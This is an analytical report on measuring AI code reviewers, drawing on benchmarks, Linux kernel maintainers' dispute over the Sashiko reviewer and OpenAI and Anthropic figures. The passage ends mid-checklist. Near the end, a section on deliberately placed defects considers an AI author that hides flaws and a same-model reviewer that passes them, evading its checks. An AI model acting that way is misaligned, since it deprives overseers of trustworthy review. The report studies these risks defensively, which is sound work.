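Crupi and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It made the same recommendation as the human reviewers for 45 of their 447 valid comments (10%), or 103 (23%) counting partial matches. People would score 100% by definition, as in other benchmarks built from human comments.

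The researchers also sampled 292 of ChatGPT's 1,189 other comments and judged 115 (39%) meaningful. One identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two long lists of domain names, but it stored the shortened second list in place of the first. But ChatGPT missed every faulty "if" condition that people had pointed out.

If 39% of all ChatGPT's other comments were meaningful, it raised about 470 valid issues that people had not mentioned. Adding the 447 human comments gives a combined list of roughly 915 issues. People raised 49% of these, and ChatGPT raised 56%, or 62% with partial matches. ChatGPT can therefore rank far behind people or slightly ahead on the same reviews, depending on what counts as ground truth.

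The second result does not show that ChatGPT was better. Some of its comments may have repeated each other, and the maintainers may have noticed minor issues without mentioning them. The researchers also did not work on these projects, so they may have misjudged some comments.

#### Reviews of benchmark tasks

Some comparisons of human and AI "reviewers" do not involve code review in the usual sense. In *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025), annotators and language models checked tasks for a programming benchmark. They judged whether each task's description was clear and whether the tests matched it, but did not look for defects in a proposed change.

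| Reviewer | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior annotator | 96% | 99% | 31% |
| Lead annotator | 96% | 96% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 37% | 15% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the models' precision was close to the annotators', but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The published rates all fit a set of 216 positive and 26 negative items, on which a reviewer that flagged everything would have a precision of 89%. The detection and false positive rates differ much more. GPT-5 missed nearly two thirds of the positive items, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged twice as many negative items as the annotators did. With so few negative items, the annotators' false positive rate could be from about 17% to 50%.

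*ProjDevBench* (2026) compared a language model with human reviewers who checked whether programs broke explicit requirements. The model agreed with the human majority in 85% of decisions. This is useful evidence about checking stated rules, but it cannot show whether the model or a typical reviewer was more accurate, because the comparison treats the majority's judgment as correct.

### Placing an AI reviewer on the 1997 scale

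A team that cannot run a matched experiment can roughly compare its AI reviewer with human reviewers using the five-level scale that Briand and colleagues built from published inspection data. The score is the detection rate multiplied by (1 − review hours per defect ÷ testing hours per defect). The most likely value for testing hours per defect is six.

Suppose people spend 1.33 hours on each real defect that the AI reports, for example 45 minutes checking three comments, only one of them correct, and 35 minutes fixing the defect. With a detection rate of 33%, about the best in CR-Bench-v2, the formula gives a score of 0.33 × (1 − 1.33 ÷ 6), or 0.26, which is level 1, the lowest. With a detection rate of 53%, the score is 0.41, which is level 3. For the same time per defect, the AI would need a detection rate above 62% to reach level 5.

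False alarms lower the score because they add to the checking time. If only 15% of the comments were correct, people would spend about 2.25 hours on each real defect. The reviewer with the 53% detection rate would then score 0.33 and drop to level 2.

These levels are only indicative. The scale does not account for defect type, because Briand and colleagues could not find consistent data. GPT-5.2 would reach level 2 on the high-severity defects in CR-Bench-v2 and level 1 on the medium-severity ones. Because successful inspection programs dominate the published data, a low level may still be close to ordinary practice.

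The formula also counts six hours of testing saved for each defect found. The defects in CR-Bench-v2 had already escaped the projects' tests, so the real saving from catching one could be much larger. The levels only rank a reviewer against other inspection programs. Briand and colleagues chose a ranking because they saw no clear basis for a minimum acceptable score. Even level 5 would therefore not prove that an AI reviewer misses few enough defects for a particular product.

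## AI review of Linux kernel patches as a field case

In March 2026 Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, released Sashiko, an AI reviewer for proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Within a few months, evaluating it had raised nearly every measurement problem described so far. Its developers had a detection rate from a large test set but no human rate to compare it with. The people who read its findings disagreed about whether most of them were right.

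### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Kernel developers propose changes by emailing patches, often in a numbered series, to public mailing lists. Each part of the kernel, called a subsystem, has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced Sashiko, a service that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review all patches sent to the main list and several others. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the code.

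The README for the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* lists eleven review stages. In each of the first seven, the model examines one aspect of the patch: its purpose, whether the code matches its description, execution flow, handling of memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware. Later stages merge duplicate concerns, drop those that the code contradicts, check the rest and rate their severity. The last stage turns the results into an email with comments on particular lines. The kernel developer Chris Mason wrote the first versions of the prompts, which include notes on individual subsystems. Sashiko also reads the surrounding code, unlike the models in CR-Bench-v2, which saw only the diff.

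### What the 53% means

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line to the patch description naming the change that introduced the bug. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs identified this way, and it found 53% of them, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The rate had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, and he credits the rise to better models, prompts and review stages.

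He did not filter the set, so it includes build failures and performance problems that he considers very hard or impossible to spot by reading code. If a tenth of the bugs could not be found by reading, Sashiko would have found 59% of the rest.

All 1,000 bugs had passed human review, so human reviewers score zero on this set by construction. The README suggests that Sashiko is therefore "in some sense" already above the human level, but Sashiko would also score zero on a set of bugs that it missed and people caught.

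The test does show what Sashiko could add to human review. Suppose a set of patches contains 100 bugs and people catch 60. If Sashiko finds 53% of the other 40, or about 21, the number that escape review falls from 40 to 19. Whatever share people catch, the number of escaped bugs falls by 53%, as long as patch authors fix everything Sashiko finds.

People caught 60 of the 100 bugs, and nobody knows how many of those Sashiko would also have found. Its detection rate on all 100 bugs could be anywhere from 21%, if it would have found none of the 60, to 81%, if it would have found all of them. Only this overall rate can be compared with a human detection rate.

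The combined figure also assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully as before. In *Development tools*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2026) hopes that the community will not let its own ability to review decline while Google donates the computing. If people in the example came to rely on Sashiko and caught only 40 bugs, and Sashiko found 53% of the rest, the total would fall from 81 to about 72.

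Some details of the test could have raised the score. Gushchin's announcement does not explain how he decided that a finding matched a known bug. If he used the same bugs to improve the prompts, the result partly reflects tuning to the test. The test set, like any built from later fixes, also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

The test has no clean patches, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate. Gushchin wrote that the project "desperately" needed better benchmarks for false alarms, and suggested a vetted set of perfect changes. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory management maintainer, doubted that the kernel contained any such changes.

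### How many of the findings are wrong?

The README puts the false alarm rate "well within" 20%, based on limited manual checks, and places most false alarms in a gray zone. It does not give the number of findings the developers checked. The developers were also judging their own tool, often on code that other people know better.

Stoakes (2026) got a much worse impression from his own patches. In his first reply to the announcement, he found Sashiko noisier than Mason's prompts run with a Claude model. Later that day, he estimated that about half of its comments on one of his patch series were noise, but added that the other half had led him to fix a number of bugs.

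Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer of memory management, then cited a hit rate of about 60%, according to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) by Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft. Stoakes pointed out that this figure counted reviews, not individual comments. A review with one real bug and four false alarms would therefore count as a hit.

Exelbierd extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory management patches, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contain a real bug, anywhere from 40% to 74% of the findings could be wrong, assuming all reviews are about the same length. The low figure applies if every finding in the reviews with a real bug is correct, and the high figure if each of those reviews contains only one correct finding.

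Other maintainers gave estimates from memory. Brost (2026) estimated that about half of the findings on graphics code were good. In May, Kozlowski (2026) wrote in *Stop false review statements* that roughly 80% to 90% of the findings were false. Guenter Roeck replied that 80% to 90% of the findings he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews.

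| Source of the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project README | Limited manual checks by the developers | Less than 20% false |
| Stoakes | One of his own patch series | About 50% noise |
| Morton, as reported by Exelbierd | Reviews with at least one real bug | About 60% |
| Brost | Graphics patches, from experience | About 50% correct |
| Kozlowski | Findings he had seen | 80% to 90% false |
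| Roeck | Findings he had seen | 80% to 90% true |

Kozlowski and Roeck may both have described their own experience accurately, because they look after different code and precision, the share of findings that are correct, depends on how many patches contain bugs. Suppose Sashiko finds 53% of bugs and raises one false alarm for every 20 patches. In a subsystem where 50 of every 100 patches contain a bug, it would produce about 27 real findings and five false alarms, a precision of 84%. Where only two in 100 contain a bug, it would produce about one real finding and five false alarms, a precision of 17%. But this requires faulty patches to be 25 times as common in one subsystem as in the other, so there must be other reasons too. Sashiko may review some subsystems more accurately, and the two men may disagree about whether a correct but trivial remark is a false alarm.

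Replies to Sashiko's emails would be a poor basis for a more reliable count because they leave out findings that nobody answered. Kozlowski had stopped reading the emails, so the count would miss many of the findings he considered worthless.

Filtering reviews by severity could reduce the noise. In March, Gushchin (2026) considered sending out only reviews that report critical or high-severity bugs. But Sashiko rates the severity of its own findings, so this works only if its ratings are reliable.

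Some findings are correct but have little to do with the patch. Exelbierd sorted his 466 findings with a program that searched for typical phrases but did not check whether the findings were correct. About 72% concerned the submitted change, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that predated the patch, while the rest fitted no category. The older bugs appeared in only 19% of reviews but took up an average of 28% of the text in those reviews. An older bug counts as a true finding in any measure of precision, although the patch's author may not feel responsible for it.

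### Should authors have to respond?

The dispute over these figures became serious when Morton wanted to make Sashiko part of the merging process. In March, in the discussion of a patch series by Stoakes, Morton complained that he would merge a series and then see a list of potential problems half a day later. He decided to wait for Sashiko's review and not apply a series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". He would also hold back any series that Sashiko could not apply to its own copy of the code.

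Stoakes objected strongly. Two of the three patch series he had revised in a 13-hour day failed to apply in Sashiko, although they applied to the memory management code. He argued that Sashiko can generate doubtful comments indefinitely, while people have to spend serious time working out what each one means. Human reviewers who stay with the subsystem also become more accurate, and maintainers learn whom to trust. He wanted Sashiko to help the maintainers under Morton rather than act as a gatekeeper and leave them to settle the doubtful cases. Another developer, Pedro Falcato, thought it should stay optional unless it was better than the maintainers.

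Morton (2026) replied that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that a hit rate of 50% is "plenty high enough" to justify checking the AI reviewer's output. He considered it a good trade if the checks meant merging less code with fewer bugs.

The break-even formula of Trębacz and colleagues supports Morton if responding is quick. Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. At 50% precision, the comments break even if a correct one saves 45 minutes, and a kernel bug that reaches users surely takes up more time than that. But Morton's rule also makes each false alarm take longer, because the patch author has to write a convincing refutation. If that takes an hour, a correct comment has to save at least an hour and a half. Catching a serious bug probably still saves much more than that, but correcting a code comment or a variable name probably doesn't.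 The formula also doesn't account for who does the work, which was much of Stoakes's complaint. Patch authors and maintainers spend the time, while most of the benefit goes to users.

Gushchin took a position between the two. He thought it reasonable to make patch authors address critical and high-severity concerns, but not every concern in a language model's review. He also asked whether people would reject a system that found every bug with 20% false alarms. Stoakes answered that the decision had to be about the tool as it was, which seems right for a rule that takes effect immediately.

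#### New findings on each resubmission

Sashiko's output varies between runs, so a revised series can receive new comments on code that has not changed. These comments may well be correct, even if the reviewer seems to the author to keep changing its demands. Suppose a series contains eight bugs, and each run has a 50% chance of finding each remaining bug. On average, the first review finds four, the second finds two, and the third finds one. Under Morton's original proposal, each round would take about two days.

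If the AI reviewer ran four times before the first report, the combined report would contain an average of 7.5 of the eight bugs, assuming the runs were independent. In practice it would contain fewer, because repeated runs of a model tend to miss the same bugs. It would also include the false alarms from all four runs, so it would need more checking.

Reviews of a long series can also miss the wider context. In a June 2026 reply about a 37-patch series, one developer said that Sashiko mostly missed it. The tool reported a missing optimization that a later patch in the series added, and it sometimes flagged a choice that the patch description had already explained. The developer regretted that there was no way to answer the review.

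#### The comparison with Intel's test bot

In May, Theodore Ts'o, a maintainer of the ext4 file system, compared Sashiko with Intel's zero-day bot, which tests kernel changes and emails reports of regressions to the mailing list. Ts'o (2026) recalled that developers accepted the bot, even though it was closed source, because its reports were useful and contained little noise. The ext4 developers treated Sashiko the same way. They first had its reviews sent only to patch authors and the maintainer, then asked for copies to go to the whole ext4 list once people were satisfied with the number of false alarms.

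Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, replied that Intel's bot was a closed program that ran open-source tools, while Sashiko is an open program that depends on a closed model. A developer can often confirm a regression reported by Intel's bot by rerunning the test, but has to reason through Sashiko's claim about a possible bug. A limit on false alarms that suited Intel's bot may therefore be too high for Sashiko. The ext4 trial is a better model than the comparison with Intel's bot, because it measured acceptance in a small group before anyone else received the emails.

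#### What a clean review is worth

Kozlowski objected mainly to Sashiko's approvals. The service had begun to send a "Reviewed-by" tag when it found nothing wrong with a patch. Kernel policy defines the tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion that the patch has no serious remaining problems, and Kozlowski argued that only a person can make such a statement. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the policy, said he had been thinking of human reviewers. Konstantin Ryabitsev added that the tag carries responsibility for the change, and that kernel tools send later messages about the code to whoever gave the tag. Gushchin stopped sending the tags and agreed to report clean results in plain text.

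The test gives a rough idea of how much weight a clean result deserves. Suppose ten of every 100 patches that pass human review contain a bug. Sashiko flags about five of these, which leaves about five faulty patches among the 95 it passes. A clean result then lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to about 5%. This is useful, but much weaker than saying the patch has no serious problems.

### When a mistaken question is useful

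Exelbierd tried to find out whether Sashiko raises more false alarms than human reviewers, but could not settle on a definition of a false alarm. He first counted any substantial comment that did not change the code. But a question can reveal work for a later patch, or make people more confident that the code is right. He then tried to measure the burden by counting comments that somebody had to read and that changed nothing. This failed too, because when two people discuss a mistaken question, the reviewer usually comes to understand the code better and is less likely to ask again, and the patch's author learns to explain it better.

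Exelbierd argues that when the question comes from a machine, the author does the same work but the machine learns nothing from the answer. If a maintainer insists on a reply, the author also has to defend their work to a machine, which Exelbierd thinks most people find hard to bear. He suggests letting trusted authors dismiss a finding without proving it wrong. A long-term record of dismissals could then show these authors where their instincts fail, although he worries that others would use such records against them.

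Some developers learn from Sashiko's mistakes. In *Neat*, a comment on LWN, calvinowens (2026) says that rejecting false alarms is often productive, but understands why someone short of time would disagree. Brost thinks that even the misses are useful for questioning the assumptions behind a patch. When pm215 called an automated tool's false alarms "pure loss" in an LWN discussion, another developer replied that they can show where the code needs a comment.

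These replies show that the author may benefit, but they don't resolve the point about the reviewer. A partial answer is that the tool's makers can learn from the feedback and improve the tool. According to Gushchin, Mason adjusted his prompts for several subsystems after reading people's replies to the AI's comments. Exelbierd doubts that such feedback would help much, because he saw almost no repeated findings across reviews. But he compared the wording of the findings, so many differently worded findings could still come from the same misunderstanding.

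The argument gives anyone measuring false alarms a reason to count wrong findings separately from findings that led to no change. Treating every finding that led to no change as waste overstates the waste more for human reviewers than for an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer can therefore be as precise as a human reviewer but less useful, and a team may reasonably hold it to a stricter limit on false alarms than a colleague whose questions are part of learning the code.

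### Developments since the summer of 2026

The project's leadership has since backed AI review. In July, Linux creator Linus Torvalds rejected anti-AI positions in a dispute over Sashiko (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). LWN's *Leading items* (2026) had reported in May that Morton was preparing to step down.

In August, the maintainer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to review patches with Meta's models. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), several leading models examine each patch to weed out invented problems. Showing people only the findings that more than one model reports should reduce false alarms, but it could also hide many real bugs. In the reviews that Stone analysed, 56% of the confirmed issues had been found by only one model. It is safer to use agreement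 between models to decide which findings people read first.

Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. The published 53% detection rate is still the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models probably find more.

Posch reports that in October the maintainers decided to drop the rule that developers must mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag offered a simple way to check whether bugs escape review more often in AI-assisted patches than in others. Without it, researchers will need another way to identify the patches an AI helped to write.

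## Deciding how far AI review of AI-written code can be relied on

A team that uses an AI reviewer has to decide which changes a person must still read. The reviewer's detection rate is not enough to decide this, because the remaining risk also depends on how many changes had a serious defect before review. If an AI wrote the code, the reviewer may miss the same defects that the AI author missed.

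### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious defect. The AI reviewer flags half of those, along with 5% of the clean changes.

| | Serious defect | No serious defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An unflagged change still has a 5.5% chance of containing a serious defect (50 of 905), down from 10% before the review. The general formula is:

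remaining risk = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the share of changes with a serious defect, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of clean changes that the reviewer flags. False alarms barely affect the remaining risk, which would be 6.5% if the reviewer flagged 20% of clean changes instead of 5%. To get that risk down to 1%, the reviewer would have to detect 91% of serious defects.

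The starting risk matters much more. If only 2% of changes had a serious defect, the same reviewer would leave a risk of 1.1%. A mediocre reviewer can be good enough for changes that rarely go wrong. Meta's system works this way, accepting only low-risk changes without human review.

Real reviewers can do worse than the one in the example. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions and a model from another company reviewed them. Over eight readings, the reviewer flagged 30% of the defective functions and 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, if a function has a 10% risk of being defective, a review that doesn't flag it lowers that risk only to 8.5%. The reviewer's task was hard because every defective function had already passed the tests available to Haiku.

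A "flag" in this calculation has to mean the reviewer rejected the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern but passed the patch anyway. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. A person who reads the comments could still stop those 16 patches, but a system that automatically merges every patch the reviewer passes would merge all 28.

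### OpenAI's figures for AI-written code

CriticGPT, a 2024 forerunner of OpenAI's code reviewer, caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, but OpenAI did not consider it suitable for everyday use. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* also tested people who started from CriticGPT's comments. These people wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did. However, their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, and they deleted comments more often than they added any. A person who reviews code after an AI may therefore mostly filter out false alarms and find little that the AI missed.

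By December 2025, OpenAI's newer reviewer was checking every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI did not publish the share of human-written pull requests that received comments, so there is no baseline for the 36%.

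The researchers also varied how much computation the reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use. They measured how many issues it found out of those that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the severe issues. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. But at every level of computation, it found fewer of the known issues in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and reducing computation hurt its performance more on Codex-written code. A team that wants to save money on review should therefore not cut computation on AI-written changes first.

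The test includes only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised, so it leaves out any defect that both reviewers overlook.

#### Why the training checker should not be the deployed reviewer

The automated checks in OpenAI's training process can use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to work out what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both jobs may fail at both. A model that learns to satisfy the checker may produce overly cautious or stylised output, which makes later review harder.

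Another reason to keep the checker used in training separate from the deployed reviewer is that training rewards code that passes the checker, so the same checker's later approval is weak evidence that the code is sound. OpenAI has only partly separated the two, because its code writer and its deployed reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

#### Has oversight weakened?

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code, which suggests that "oversight is not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledge that they have no direct measurement and that the two kinds of pull request may differ. The response rate is a poor substitute, because it can fall for opposite reasons. In this invented example, authors fix every real defect that the reviewer reports and ignore every false alarm:

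| Per 1,000 changes | Human-written | AI-written, fewer defects | AI-written, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Defects found and fixed | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| False alarms | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Response rate | 53% | 46% | 46% |
| Defects missed | 100 | 75 | 125 |

The last two columns have the same response rate and number of comments. In one, the AI writes better code and the reviewer works as well as before. In the other, the reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, and 125 defects get through instead of 100.

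Developers may also respond differently to comments on code they did not write. In a talk on the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment and discovering only after an hour of close study that it was right. Someone who knows the code less well could easily give up sooner.

OpenAI also says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This is better evidence because it concerns defects that got past review. But the company gives no numbers and does not separate AI-written from human-written code, and better coding models could also explain the drop. The published figures do not show that oversight is as strong as before. The budget experiment comes closest to measuring detection, and it found a disadvantage on AI-written code.

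### Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer

Anthropic released a code review product in March 2026, modelled on the system it runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and the last comes from its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026.

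| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments | 16% before, 54% after |
| Pull requests of more than 1,000 lines | 84% had findings, with an average of 7.5 issues |
| Pull requests of fewer than 50 lines | 31% had findings, with an average of 0.5 issues |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | less than 1% |
| Bugs behind past claude.ai incidents that the reviewer would have caught | about a third |

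Engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so the false-alarm rate may be higher than the figure of less than 1%. The share of pull requests that get comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many more defects the company catches.

The last row is the most useful for deciding on oversight because it covers bugs that caused real trouble. All of them had got past the checks in use at the time, so the figure measures what AI review would have added to those checks. But Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers made and missed, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude finds bugs in code that Claude wrote. By May 2026, such code made up more than 80% of what the company merged.

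A larger volume of code can also cancel out the benefit of AI review. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the new code has as many bugs per line as the old and AI review catches a third of those that would otherwise escape, more than five times as many bugs escape per day as in 2024. The reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight to keep that number from rising. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates its productivity gain, but each line can still contain a bug.

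#### Removing the human reviewer

In March, Anthropic wrote that its product would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". By July, its Claude Code team had begun skipping human review for some changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that a designated owner always reviews the most critical changes by hand, but that the AI reviewer increasingly handles changes to the product's "outer layers" alone.

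Wu said it took more than six months to reach that point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped human review for files in which the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch the problem.

Teams can sensibly decide file by file how far to rely on AI review, because both the starting risk and the detection rate vary across a code base. But a perfect record can be weak evidence. If the AI reviewer has caught all 30 known issues, its true miss rate could still be about 10%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 issues without a miss, the limit is about 1%. The record also includes only issues that somebody noticed. Once people stop reading a file, the team learns of a miss only when it causes trouble, unless people still check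 a sample.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose a second reviewer, which also detects half of the serious defects and flags 5% of clean changes, reads the same 1,000 changes. If the two reviewers miss defects independently, 25 serious defects remain, and a change that both approve has a 3% chance of containing one. If they miss exactly the same defects, 50 remain and the chance is nearly 6%, so the second approval adds nothing. Defects that are hard for both reviewers to find make overlap-based estimates of missed defects too low, and they also make a second approval look more reassuring than it is.

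The share of defects a reviewer finds also depends on the code's author. A reviewer that finds half of all defects on average may find far fewer of those left by a particular model.

#### Programs written independently

The classic evidence that programmers working independently make the same mistakes is a 1986 study of N-version programming, in which several programs do the same job and the system uses the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

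The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures.

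AI coding agents also make correlated mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

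Using a different coding tool helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

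These experiments are only indirect evidence about review, because they studied writing programs rather than reviewing them. A reviewer may notice a mistake in someone else's code that it would have made itself.

#### Models that judge or review other models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so errors could become more alike as models improve.

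When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This resembles a reviewer approving the author's mistake, although a multiple-choice question allows far fewer different errors than a program does.

An AI reviewer may also favor its own work. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 research by Panickssery and others on models that prefer their own output. In Kim and colleagues' data, some judge models clearly overrated other models from the same company, so caution is warranted when the same company developed both the model that wrote the code and the one reviewing it.

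*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and other models found 150 errors planted in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the logs, Opus had written. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better than Opus. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also does not show how often a model misses its own mistakes.

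Dong tested reviewers on mistakes that a model had actually made when writing scientific code. Over eight readings, a model from another company flagged 73% of the defective programs, while the model that wrote the code flagged 26%. The outside model also flagged twice as many correct programs, 36% against 18%, so part of the gap reflects a greater tendency to flag programs, whether defective or not. The model that wrote the code was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and its limited ability probably explains some of the rest.

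The threshold for objecting mattered even more in Dong's test on general code. A stronger model from the author's company rejected far fewer defective functions than the outside model did. But when any finding counted, including those it rated too minor to block the change, the stronger model flagged 59% of the defective functions and the outside model flagged 35%. The stronger model also flagged more of the correct functions, 34% against 19%.

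These results favor a reviewer from a different company than the author's, provided it is at least as capable as the best reviewer available from the author's company. They do not justify treating the author and reviewer as independent, so a team has to test the particular pair it uses.

#### Misses that start with the specification

Some shared misses happen because neither model was told what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument and calls it a structural problem that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. In Dong's general test, models from three families missed 57 of the 110 defective functions in every reading. Two model raters agreed that for 44 of the 57, the written specification did not determine the result that the hidden tests required.

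A better reviewer will not reliably fix such cases, but a clearer specification or tests written by someone other than the author can. Automatic checks also fail differently from AI models. Dong had a program and an AI reviewer check scientific reports with planted errors. The program, which traced each number to its source, caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 in which the report, data and log were all wrong in the same way. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

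### Defects placed on purpose

Fagan's inspections and the field studies that followed covered code whose authors wanted it to work, so their detection rates are averages over accidental mistakes. Those rates are weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch a deliberate defect, because an author who wants a defect to get through can choose its type and location. Even the vulnerabilities that Braz and colleagues planted imitated common accidental mistakes.

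Limited evidence suggests that deliberate defects are harder to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that bugs that contractors inserted and tried to make subtle were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs used for comparison. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the natural bugs were all ones that a person had already noticed.

This matters for AI-written code because an AI author may not be honest. Trębacz and colleagues mention both accidental and intentional flaws as reasons for review, and say they watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. The risk is greater when the author and reviewer are the same model, because whatever led the author to leave a defect could also lead the reviewer to pass it. The detection rate for such defects in the clean-review calculation could then be close to zero,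 even if the measured average is high.

A good score on accidental defects should therefore never count as evidence about deliberate ones. A team worried about deliberate defects needs a separate test, run by people with no stake in the result, and protection that works even if review fails. The team can limit what new code can access, monitor what the code does in use, and have a person who understands the code approve changes to security controls. OpenAI likewise treats review as one of several safeguards, along with monitoring the model's reasoning and actions.

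### A checklist for the decision

An AI reviewer can work alongside a person who reviews as before, review the change first so that a person reads it after the AI's findings have been dealt with, or replace the person. Each option relies less on human checking than the one before it and needs more evidence. All measurements should use the team's own changes, with separate results for AI-written code and for serious defects.

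| Role of the AI reviewer | What to measure first | When to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supplements a person | Share of findings that are wrong; response rate for correct findings; defects found that people missed | No more than 10% to 20% of findings are wrong, and the extra defects are worth the time spent checking |
| Precedes a person | All of the above; how many of the AI's misses people find with and without its review | People and AI together catch more serious defects than people alone |
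| Replaces a person | Share of changes with a serious defect; detection rate of the AI's verdicts and of the people it would replace; overlap between the author's mistakes and the reviewer's misses | The remaining risk is acceptable and no higher than after human review, mistakes are easy to reverse, and a deliberate defect could do little harm |

If people and the AI reviewer currently both read every change, the AI reviewer alone should be compared with the two together before it replaces the people. In the example of 1,000 changes, a person who independently catches half of the serious defects reduces the number that escape from 50 to 25, so removing that person would raise it back to 50.

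To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved changes contain a serious defect, a team would need to read about 300 randomly chosen ones carefully and find no serious defects. This assumes the readers catch every serious defect. If they catch only half, the team needs to read about 600. Few teams can do this for every part of a code base, so they should start with the parts where a defect would do the least harm.

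After the decision, the team should continue to monitor:

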